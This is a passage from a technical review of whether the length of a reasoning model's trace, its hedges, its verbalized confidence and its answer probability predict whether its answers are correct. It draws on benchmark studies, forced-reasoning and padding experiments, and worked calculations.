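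Adjusting for length can't show whether hedging or length is the underlying signal. If uncertainty makes a model both hedge more and write more, the adjustment also removes most of the effect of uncertainty. The number of hedges relative to length, another way to allow for longer traces, still had an AUROC of 0.611. Wang also found that hedges carry some information beyond length in ARC puzzles. After he controlled for length, model and puzzle, failed attempts had about 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than successful ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69). In relational reasoning, the estimate was too uncertain to show a difference.

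Token probability seemed to relate differently to correctness when the model reasoned. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including length, agreement between the eight answers and the probability of the answer's tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer probability was 0.129 with reasoning off, so a more probable answer counted in favor of being correct, but −0.176 with reasoning on, so it counted against. He suggests that a trace commits the model to an answer before the model states it, so the stated answer's probability reflects how firmly the model has committed.

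The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the reversal is weak. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in both modes. The weights come from a single fit without margins of error. They also measure what answer probability adds to the other five signals, so a signal with a negative weight can still predict correctness when used alone.

### Whether answer format explains the conflict

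Devic and colleagues found that length became useful only after reasoning post-training, while Althoubi found it just as useful in models without that training. He argues that both results are correct and that they differ because of answer format. Most of the questions in Devic and colleagues' study are multiple choice. Althoubi says response length barely varies on such questions but varies widely on open-ended math.

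Guessing gives one reason to expect lower scores on multiple choice. If a model doesn't know an answer and picks at random, its lucky guesses look the same as its unlucky ones. Suppose it has accuracy a, and a random guess is right with probability c. If it either knows an answer or guesses, the share of questions it knows is

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could only rank lucky guesses at chance. The highest AUROC it could reach is

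K/a + ½ (1 − K) c/a

With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B answered 63 percent of the four-option GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. If it guessed at random whenever it could not solve a question, it would have solved about half of them, and the ceiling would be 0.90. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the ceiling was at least 0.98 for all eight models. Guessing can therefore explain some of the low scores on GPQA-Diamond but hardly any on MMLU-Pro.

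The two short-answer data sets in the earlier study test the format explanation better, because the models had no options to choose from. On TriviaQA, the average AUROC of length over the three prompts was 0.66 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model and 0.73 to 0.84 for the larger reasoning models. On NonambigQA, it was 0.57 for the ordinary model and 0.67 to 0.73 for the reasoning models. Reasoning post-training evidently made a difference here without any change in format. The gap narrowed when the prompt asked for five guesses. The ordinary model then reached 0.76 on TriviaQA, perhaps because listing guesses made its responses longer when it had several candidates.

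Some multiple-choice results also don't fit Althoubi's account. He says his multiple-choice range, which ends at 0.798, contains all the earlier results. But length had an AUROC of 0.83 for iw-SFT on MMLU and 0.82 for Skywork-OR1 on the medical questions in MedQA.

The amount of written work a question requires may be a better explanation. Competition problems with more steps take more text and are usually harder, so length can predict errors on them even for models without reasoning post-training. A trivia question requires no written work, so an ordinary model is unlikely to write more when its confidence is low. A reasoning model may try several answers first, which makes the length of its output more informative.

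If this is right, the AUROCs of around 0.9 on MATH-500 may reflect the difficulty of the problems more than the model's doubt about a particular answer. Althoubi released the length and grade of all eight answers to every problem, so anyone could test this by calculating an AUROC only from pairs of answers to the same problem, so that differences in difficulty can't inflate it.

### Unfinished traces and biased graders

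Some long traces are graded wrong because they never reach an answer. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens per response, which was nearly always enough on MATH-500, but on AIME, 8 to 11 percent of responses in each of the four reasoning settings hit the limit. Responses without an answer made up 25 to 35 percent of those graded wrong.

These failures raise the AUROC of length, but detecting them is not much use because a user can already see that the answer is missing. If 30 percent of the wrong responses are unfinished and longer than every correct one, an overall AUROC of 0.90 falls to about 0.86 among the responses that contain an answer.

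Devic and colleagues set a much lower limit of 4,096 tokens in their main tests. They raised it to 8,192 for the study of forking tokens, where they also let the models pick tokens partly at random. The average AUROC of length was 0.728 for OpenThinker2 and 0.693 for Skywork-OR1, only about 0.02 below the main results. The 4,096-token limit is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that length predicted correct answers.

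Graders can cause a similar problem when they make more mistakes on long answers. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers and gets 70 right in each group, so length has an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 20 of the correct long answers, the recorded results are 70 right and 30 wrong for short answers, and 50 right and 50 wrong for long ones. The grader's mistakes alone raise the AUROC of short length to 0.60.

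*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski and colleagues, 2025) shows that evaluation results are distorted whenever the grader and the confidence signal share a bias. A larger sample doesn't help, because the distortion is systematic. According to Althoubi's summary of the results, token count was competitive with other signals when the grader measured word overlap with a reference answer, but ranked last when the grader was insensitive to length. The same problem could affect verbalized confidence if the grader is a language model that gives higher scores to a certain writing style.

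Althoubi avoided most of this by checking for an exact match with the correct number or letter. But the Gemma models sometimes gave a calculated value instead of one of the offered letters. These responses counted as wrong and tended to be longer, which Althoubi says raises the Gemma models' length scores on multiple choice.

In the earlier study, a Qwen2.5 model graded the answers. The prompts included an instruction to give a concise final answer, and a grader is unlikely to make a mistake when that answer is one of a few letters. Any bias toward a certain length would matter more on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where the grader has to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing.

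### Several answers to one question

Comparing answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then compared the accuracy of the answers with the shortest, a random and the longest trace. They left out unfinished traces, so missing answers didn't affect the comparison. The table gives the percentage correct on 90 problems from three math contests and on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

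| Model | Math: shortest | Math: random | Math: longest | Science: shortest | Science: random | Science: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super (49B) | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill (32B) | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ (32B) | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

The longest trace was less accurate than a random one in every case, by 12 to 19 points in math and 5 to 13 in science. The shortest trace was usually more accurate than a random one, but by a smaller margin, and QwQ's 2.2-point gain in math amounts to only two problems. An unusually long trace is therefore a better reason to doubt an answer than a short trace is to trust one.

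This is the best evidence that length reflects something about the particular attempt. But length is hard to use without other attempts at the same problem for comparison, since a 9,000-token trace may be short for one contest problem and long for another.

The difference also disappeared on the hardest multiple-choice questions. Hassid and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by how often each model got them right. On the hardest third of the math problems, wrong traces were longer than correct ones in all four models. On the hardest third of the multiple-choice science questions, wrong traces were as long as correct ones or slightly shorter. Many of the correct answers to these science questions may have been lucky guesses, which would have traces much like those of wrong answers.

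Hassid and colleagues also counted words such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively". Among traces of similar length, the correct ones contained fewer of these words in almost every comparison, with DeepSeek-R1's math traces an exception. This is further evidence that hedges carry information about correctness that length alone doesn't.

In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) collected ten responses to each of 150 math problems from two small distilled models and kept the problems with both right and wrong responses. On the same problem, wrong responses were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens in the smaller model and 5,910 in the larger. A few extremely long responses can strongly affect averages like these, so they don't show how reliably the shorter of two responses is right.

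*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked repeated responses to each question by length and found that accuracy rose and then fell as responses got longer. Correct responses were most common among the short and moderately long ones. Very short traces may leave out a necessary step, just as people with a low decision bound answer quickly and make more mistakes.

On some tasks, longer traces come with slightly better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) scored models on how well they recovered the causal relationships described in a text. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter. Most of the models' scores rose a little with trace length, but the correlation was statistically reliable for only two models, and below 0.2 for both. A text can contain many causal relationships,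 so a model that stops early may miss some of them.

Even where wrong traces are clearly longer on average, their lengths overlap a great deal with those of correct traces. Across four benchmarks and three models, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, but concluded that length is not enough to decide whether to trust a single answer. These figures combine different questions and models, so difficulty probably accounts for some of the gap.

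### Choosing answers by length

Hassid and colleagues turned their finding into a method called short-m@k. It runs k attempts in parallel, stops them all when the first m have finished reasoning, and takes the most common answer among those m. With m = 1, it uses the answer from the first trace to finish. This version did better than a full vote among all k attempts when the computing budget was small, but in three of the four models the full vote did better once there were enough attempts. Waiting for three traces worked better at larger budgets. It was about 2 points more accurate than a full vote for QwQ at 80,000 tokens per question, and about 4 points more accurate for DeepSeek-R1 at 100,000 tokens. The method also takes less time because it doesn't wait for the longest trace.

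Althoubi got a less encouraging result by keeping all eight answers and weighting them by confidence. He tried seven weighting methods on eight model settings and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. One method used length, five used other signals, and one used the fitted formula. After a correction for the number of tests, no combination was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Without the correction, five reached the usual significance threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

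The signals may still contain information, because a test like this could easily miss a small benefit. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5 percent of cases, which left few chances for weighting to improve the result. In the other 1,010 cases, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time.

Votes are hard to improve partly because reasoning models tend to repeat their mistakes. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same problem matched 38 percent of the time with reasoning off and 51 percent with it on. The rate also rose with reasoning on at both model sizes on all five benchmarks. When most samples share one wrong answer, only very uneven weights can overturn it.

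The null result also may not apply to votes over more traces or to better signals. Liu and colleagues weighted votes by their trained network's scores and beat plain majority voting on several benchmarks. They sampled far more traces from a much weaker model, so the weights had more chances to change the result.

### Length in comparisons between models

Models that write longer reasoning traces are often more accurate than models that write shorter ones, even though each model's own longer traces are more often wrong. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Latency-Response Theory Model* by adapting a method from educational testing, where response times can improve estimates of a student's ability based on right and wrong answers. They replaced response time with reasoning length and applied the method to more than 80 open models on four sets of math problems.

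Each model i has an ability θᵢ and a speed τᵢ. For question j,

P(correct) = Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)

log(length) = ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ + noise

Here bⱼ is higher for easier questions, and ωⱼ is higher for questions that need more reasoning. The parameter aⱼ is how strongly accuracy on that question depends on ability, and φⱼ is how strongly length depends on speed. The parameter ρ is the correlation between ability and speed across models.

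More able models were slower on all four sets, which makes ρ negative. For example, if ρ is −0.6 and a question has a = 1, b = 0, ω = 7 and φ = 0.5, a model with an ability of 1 has an 84 percent chance of being right and typically writes about 1,480 tokens. A model with an ability of −1 has a 16 percent chance and typically writes about 810. Someone who pooled the two models' answers would find that longer traces are more often correct.

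Knowing that a model tends to write long traces helps to estimate its ability. Xu and colleagues report that their method predicts answers to new questions better than one that uses only accuracy. Across models, longer traces probably go with higher accuracy because reasoning post-training increases both. Making a given model write more wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

The method also can't identify which of a model's answers to trust, because it assumes that length and correctness are independent once the question and the model's ability and speed are known. If so, a trace unusually long for a particular model and question is no more likely to be wrong than a short one. The repeated answers that Hassid and colleagues collected contradict this. The assumption may be reasonable for ranking models, but it leaves out the variation that a confidence signal depends on.

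## When reasoning length disagrees with a model's other confidence signals

Reasoning length, verbalized confidence and token probability can all help separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones, but they sometimes conflict on the same answer. For example, a trace may be five times the model's usual length and still end with "95% confident". Which signal to trust depends on why they conflict. Often the cause is who decided when the reasoning would stop, or what the model had written before it answered.

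### Changing how long the model reasons

When a model stops reasoning can change even if the question and the model's knowledge stay the same. Users can choose a higher effort setting or cap the number of tokens, and developers can penalize long traces during training. After such a penalty, an 800-token trace may reflect as much doubt as a 2,000-token trace did before. A cap of 4,096 tokens cuts traces that would have run to 5,000 and 30,000 tokens to the same length. Pooling answers from different settings can reverse the relation between length and accuracy, as it can when people switch between hurrying and taking care.

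Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, measured what happens when experimenters, rather than the model, set the reasoning length. They gave 270 questions, mostly fact retrieval and math, to a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If the model was about to stop reasoning before using its token budget, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, they ended the reasoning, and the model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The table compares no reasoning with a budget of 200 tokens.

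| Questions | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC of verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Fact retrieval | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Math | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Math | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |

On the fact questions, the output became 14 times longer but accuracy hardly changed. Anyone who read the extra length as doubt would have wrongly concluded that the answers had become less reliable. Across all the questions, 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning made verbalized confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.80. Average confidence stayed at about 95 percent for correct answers and fell to about 80 percent for wrong ones.

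A long trace can be a reason to doubt an answer if the model reasoned at length without being made to. But stated confidence became more reliable when researchers made the model reason longer, so a long trace produced this way can be a reason to take that confidence more seriously.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no estimate of its uncertainty to report until it has written out some alternatives. To test this, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the reasoning traces and estimate how likely each candidate answer was to be the final one. When the traces were about 3,400 tokens long, the spread of these estimates predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the original model's stated confidence.

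This support is weaker than it appears. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.57, so they shared only about a third of their variation. The prompt also told the original model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so GPT-4o-mini may have read that confidence directly in the trace. The spread of ten direct answers to each question had an AUROC of 0.88, so information about uncertainty was available without any reasoning. The model may have had this information but been unable to express it as a number.

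### Making a model continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used the same "Wait" technique on three small distilled models and three sets of math problems. For one combination of model and problem set, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other combinations.

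The researchers then sampled several answers from the smallest model after each added "Wait". The answers varied more as the reasoning got longer, and the variation grew steeply once accuracy started to fall. Length and uncertainty increased together here because the forced length caused the uncertainty. Length was also a misleading signal between 385 and 1,100 tokens, because the longer traces were more accurate.

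Ghosal and colleagues suggest that even the early gain is an illusion, produced by more varied answers rather than better reasoning. In their simple model, answers and rewards both follow bell curves. If d is the distance between the average answer and the best one, and S is the sum of the two curves' variances, the expected reward is proportional to

exp(−d²/(2S)) / √S

The expression is highest when S equals d². With d = 2 and a reward variance of 1, it is 0.14 when the answers don't vary, 0.30 when their variance is 3, and 0.22 when their variance is 15. Some variation helps because the model occasionally gets the right answer by chance.

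But this works only if the model's typical answer is wrong. When the typical answer is right, d is 0 and any extra variation lowers the reward. The typical answer of a model with 82 percent accuracy is usually right, so it seems more likely that the first few hundred extra tokens corrected some mistakes. The variance explanation fits the later decline better.

In another test, the researchers gave every trace the same number of tokens, with budgets from 256 to 16,384. At each budget, length has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 as a confidence signal, however much the model's uncertainty varies between questions.

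### Adding text that has nothing to do with the question

Forced reasoning can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. *U-Space* avoids this problem with a padding experiment on 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is. Google's Gemma 4 model first answered each question with an empty reasoning trace. The researchers then filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3...") and placed the same answer after it. At every length, they checked that the model would still choose this answer.

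A good measure of uncertainty should hardly change, since counting provides no information about snow. The table shows what happened to the estimates.

| Estimate | How it works | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|
| Summed negative log probability | Adds up how improbable each token was | Rose |
| TokUR | Adds noise to the model's weights and sums the changes in its predictions | Rose |
| Average negative log probability | Averages how improbable each token was | Fell toward the level of the counting text |
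| Predictive entropy | Averages how widely probability is spread over possible next tokens | Fell toward the level of the counting text |
| Self-certainty and DeepConf | Average how strongly the model favors some next tokens over others | Moved toward the level of the counting text, so the model looked surer |
| Probability of the first token | Ignores all later tokens | Stayed nearly constant |
| Internal uncertainty alignment | Compares the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning with directions linked to words of doubt | Changed modestly, then leveled off |

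Adding counting tokens to a response can raise the sum of its negative log probabilities while lowering their average. Suppose the answer token has a negative log probability of 0.5 and each counting token has one of 0.001. Adding 20,000 counting tokens raises the sum from 0.5 to 20.5 and lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.001. The model then looks much less certain by the sum and much more certain by the average, although its answer is the same.

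Counting is an extreme kind of filler. Real traces contain repetition and checking, which are less predictable than the next number and may affect the answer. The experiment also used very easy questions and tested only one model. Still, it is good evidence that some uncertainty estimates change with length for purely mechanical reasons.

The same weakness appeared in ordinary traces. *U-Space* sorted the responses of three models into ten groups by length and calculated each signal's AUROC within the groups. TokUR, which sums over tokens, fell from 0.696 to 0.602, while predictive entropy, which averages over them, fell only from 0.673 to 0.658. Length itself fell from 0.686 to 0.524, but that is not evidence against it, because traces in the same group have nearly the same length.

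### Reasoning that raises the probability of the answer

A model often reaches a conclusion in its reasoning before it states its final answer. If its reasoning ends with "so the gap is 3 inches", it will almost certainly answer "3 inches" and assign that answer a high probability, even if the true gap is 2 inches. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They studied it in vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

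The table shows their results for 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models on MathVista, a set of math questions with pictures. The last three columns measure how well each signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer probability | Self-reported confidence | Agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.473 | 0.345 |
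| Same model, prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.557 | 0.684 |
| Version trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.291 | 0.767 |

The models that reasoned were more accurate, but their answer probabilities were worse at identifying errors. In the model trained to reason, answer probability was almost useless for this. Agreement among answers became more useful, because separate attempts can reach different answers even when the model assigns each one a high probability. On pet-breed identification, however, agreement's score fell from 0.525 without reasoning to 0.264 with it, although Welch and colleagues describe agreement as reliable across all their data sets.

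To test their explanation, they took 3,900 traces from a different set of image questions, choosing traces that mentioned the predicted answer. They then blanked out every exact mention and recalculated the answer's probability. Answer probability scored 0.498 without reasoning, 0.141 with reasoning and 0.475 after the blanking. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.210. The predicted answers were identical in all the versions with reasoning, so the improvement must come from the probabilities. This is strong evidence that repeating an answer inflates its probability. The method is less suitable for math, where blanking out numbers may also destroy the calculation.

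Reasoning generally raises answer probability, but longer traces went with lower confidence on every measure, even after the researchers controlled for whether the answers were correct. Both findings can hold if longer traces raise the probability less. For example, an answer might have a probability of 0.60 without reasoning, 0.98 after an easy 200-token trace and 0.93 after a difficult 2,000-token one. Althoubi also used commitment to a conclusion to explain the reversed sign of answer probability in his formula.

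### Reading hedges and checks instead of length

Two traces of equal length can contain very different reasoning. One may repeatedly raise doubts and leave them open, while the other checks each doubt and resolves it. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, propose a measure of this difference because they consider length inconsistent across models. They count hedges, such as "maybe" and "not sure", and checking expressions, such as "let me check", and calculate

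hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

A higher score means more unresolved doubt. A trace with six hedges scores 2 if it has two checks and 0.5 if it has eleven. Because models express doubt in different words, the researchers build a separate word list for each model from 90 of its traces, without needing to know which answers were right.

They tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Four showed their full reasoning traces, and three commercial models showed only summaries. The table gives average AUROCs.

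| Signal | All seven models | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Length and verbalized confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Ratio and verbalized confidence (SelfDoubt) | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |

The ratio did better than length when each was used alone. When each was combined with verbalized confidence, its advantage was small and not statistically reliable across all seven models. The advantage was reliable only for the models with full traces, and length did slightly better for those with summaries.

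Traces without hedges made up a quarter of the total and were right 96.1 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for all traces. Their share depended heavily on the model. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries had no hedges, compared with only seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and just four of those seven answers were right. Traces without hedges are also probably shorter and come from easier questions, so length and difficulty may explain some of their higher accuracy. Pandey and colleagues raise the 96.1 percent figure to 99.4 percent after finding that most of the 54 apparent errors came from bad answer keys, grading mistakes or ambiguous questions. But they reviewed only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers that a bad answer key marked right.

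*U-Space* counted how many different words from a published list of uncertainty terms appeared in each trace. The count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.559 to 0.634 in three models, compared with 0.677 to 0.701 for length. A general list of uncertainty terms is evidently a poor substitute for one fitted to the model. The later abstract of *SELFDOUBT* on the ICML conference site describes the method more modestly, as a "lightweight trace-level failure diagnostic", where the earlier version called it "production-ready".

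The wording of a trace may also differ from the model's internal confidence, which is hard to measure. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) estimated confidence at each step of a trace from the model's token probabilities, from its internal activity, and by regenerating the step to see whether it came out the same. In an 8-billion-parameter distilled model, the token-probability estimate was highest for contest math and lowest for legal questions, while the regeneration estimate was highest for legal questions. A model can evidently be fairly sure of each step and still get the answer wrong, since all three estimates were between 0.65 and 0.73 on a set of expert questions that the distilled model answered correctly only 6 percent of the time.

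### Four premises behind length as a confidence signal

The argument that a long trace indicates low confidence has four premises:

1. Unresolved uncertainty prolongs the trace.
2. The stopping policy is the same for all the answers in the comparison.
3. Little of the length is fixed overhead.
4. Length adds information beyond the visible difficulty of the question.

Uncertainty probably lengthens some traces, since a model's wrong attempts at a question tend to be longer than its correct ones. But models often keep writing after they have reached a correct solution. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, which turns correct answers into wrong ones. Verbose traces are long even though the answer was never in doubt, while in harmful ones the extra reasoning causes the error instead of revealing earlier uncertainty.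 A trace can also be long because the task requires many steps, as in letter counting. An experiment in *U-Space* comes close to testing whether uncertainty causes longer reasoning. Pushing a model's internal activity toward uncertainty made it hesitate even on simple questions. A direct test would measure how much longer its traces became.

It is hard to verify that a model's stopping policy is constant. Keeping the model and effort setting the same is necessary but may not be enough, because a model has no separate bound that stays fixed from one question to the next. Training shapes when the model stops reasoning, and its tendency to stop may depend on the topic or format of the question. For example, a model that learned to check equations carefully might write long traces even for math it finds easy. Comparing repeated attempts at one question under the same settings largely avoids this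 problem.

The premise about overhead is stronger than the argument needs, because a constant overhead wouldn't change the order of the traces. The trouble comes from overhead that varies. Suppose doubt makes length vary with a standard deviation of 300 tokens, and unrelated habits make it vary with a standard deviation of 900. The correlation between length and doubt is then

300 / √(300² + 900²) = 0.32

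The wide spread in the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces for simple sentences suggests that variation of this size is realistic.

Comparisons of a model's repeated attempts at the same question, which hold difficulty constant, suggest that length adds some information beyond difficulty. But anyone who has 20 traces also has 20 answers and can count how many agree, and Althoubi found no reliable improvement from weighting these votes by length. Someone with only one trace has more use for length as a signal, but can't tell how much of it comes from the question's difficulty and how much from doubt about the answer.

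### A long trace with 95 percent confidence

Suppose a model usually writes about 2,000 tokens for questions about charts. On one such question it writes 9,000, states 95 percent confidence, and assigns its answer a probability of 0.99.

The answer probability deserves the least weight, because the reasoning trace has probably already stated the answer. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can recalculate the answer's probability with those mentions blanked out, or with the whole trace removed. If it drops from 0.99 to 0.50, the original figure mostly reflected what the model had already written in the trace.

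How far to trust the stated confidence depends on the model's track record. If this model says "95 percent" after most of its answers, and 80 percent of those answers are right, then 80 percent is the better starting estimate. The stated number is also less reliable if the model gave it without reasoning first, since the DeepSeek study found that such confidence was barely better than chance. Asking the question again can reveal overconfidence. If the model gives a different answer, also with 95 percent confidence, at least one of the two figures must be far too high.

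Long reasoning can come from a different effort setting, a loop or irrelevant text, so it helps to rule these out first and then find where the answer stopped changing. If the model reached its answer after 1,500 tokens and spent the rest checking it, the extra length is only a weak reason for doubt. If it was still switching between answers after 8,500 tokens, a stated confidence of 95 percent is hard to believe. Many hedges and few checks in the trace are also a reason for doubt.

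Hypothetical rates can show how the signals might combine. If the model is right on 80 percent of chart questions, its odds of being right are 4 to 1.

| Signal | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability of at least 0.99 | 97% | 90% | × 1.08 |
| Stated confidence of at least 95% | 70% | 30% | × 2.33 |
| Trace among the longest fifth | 12% | 50% | × 0.24 |

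The first two signals raise the odds to about 10 to 1, or 91 percent, and the length lowers them to about 2.4 to 1, or 71 percent. Multiplying this way assumes that the signals are independent among correct answers and among wrong ones. They probably aren't, because longer traces went with lower confidence even after Welch and colleagues controlled for correctness. The 71 percent is therefore a rough estimate, but it shows why a long trace can outweigh a high answer probability and a high stated confidence.

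Running the question several more times is worthwhile if the answer matters. Agreement among the answers was the best of the signals on MathVista once the models reasoned, and measuring it requires no access to token probabilities. Ghosal and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of tokens, taking the most common answer from separate attempts was more accurate than extending one trace. But ten matching answers can all contain the same mistake, so a question with serious consequences also needs a check that doesn't rely on the same model, such as measuring the chart.

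### Whether models use their own length as a cue

People seem to become less confident when a decision takes longer, even when someone else causes the delay. A language model could also become less confident after a longer reasoning trace, because the trace remains in its input when it answers or states its confidence. The correlation between long traces and low self-reported confidence is consistent with this, but the model might be responding to the hedges and abandoned attempts in long traces rather than to their length.

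The forced reasoning in the DeepSeek study offers some evidence against the simple rule that longer reasoning means lower confidence. Under that rule, the extra reasoning should have lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike, but average confidence stayed at about 95 percent for correct answers and fell only for wrong ones. This evidence isn't decisive, because the extra reasoning also changed which answers were correct. In the padding experiment, the internal measure of uncertainty changed only modestly as the trace grew to 20,000 tokens, which suggests that length alone has a limited effect, at least when the added text is plainly irrelevant.

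Models use some form of confidence to control their behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option not to answer. Low confidence predicted abstaining far better than the alternatives they tested, which included features of the question's wording. Directly pushing one model's internal activity toward high confidence also made it abstain less often, and pushing it toward low confidence had the opposite effect. Verbalized confidence predicted abstaining even after they accounted for answer probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

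Three of the four models could use at most three tokens to answer, so the study can't show whether reasoning length contributes to confidence. Combining its method with padding could test this. A researcher would add neutral text to a trace, check that the answer and its probability stayed the same, and then ask the model for a confidence rating or let it abstain. If the model became less confident or abstained more often as the text grew, it would be using length as a cue. Repeating the test with hedges in the added text would show how much of the effect comes from expressions of doubt.
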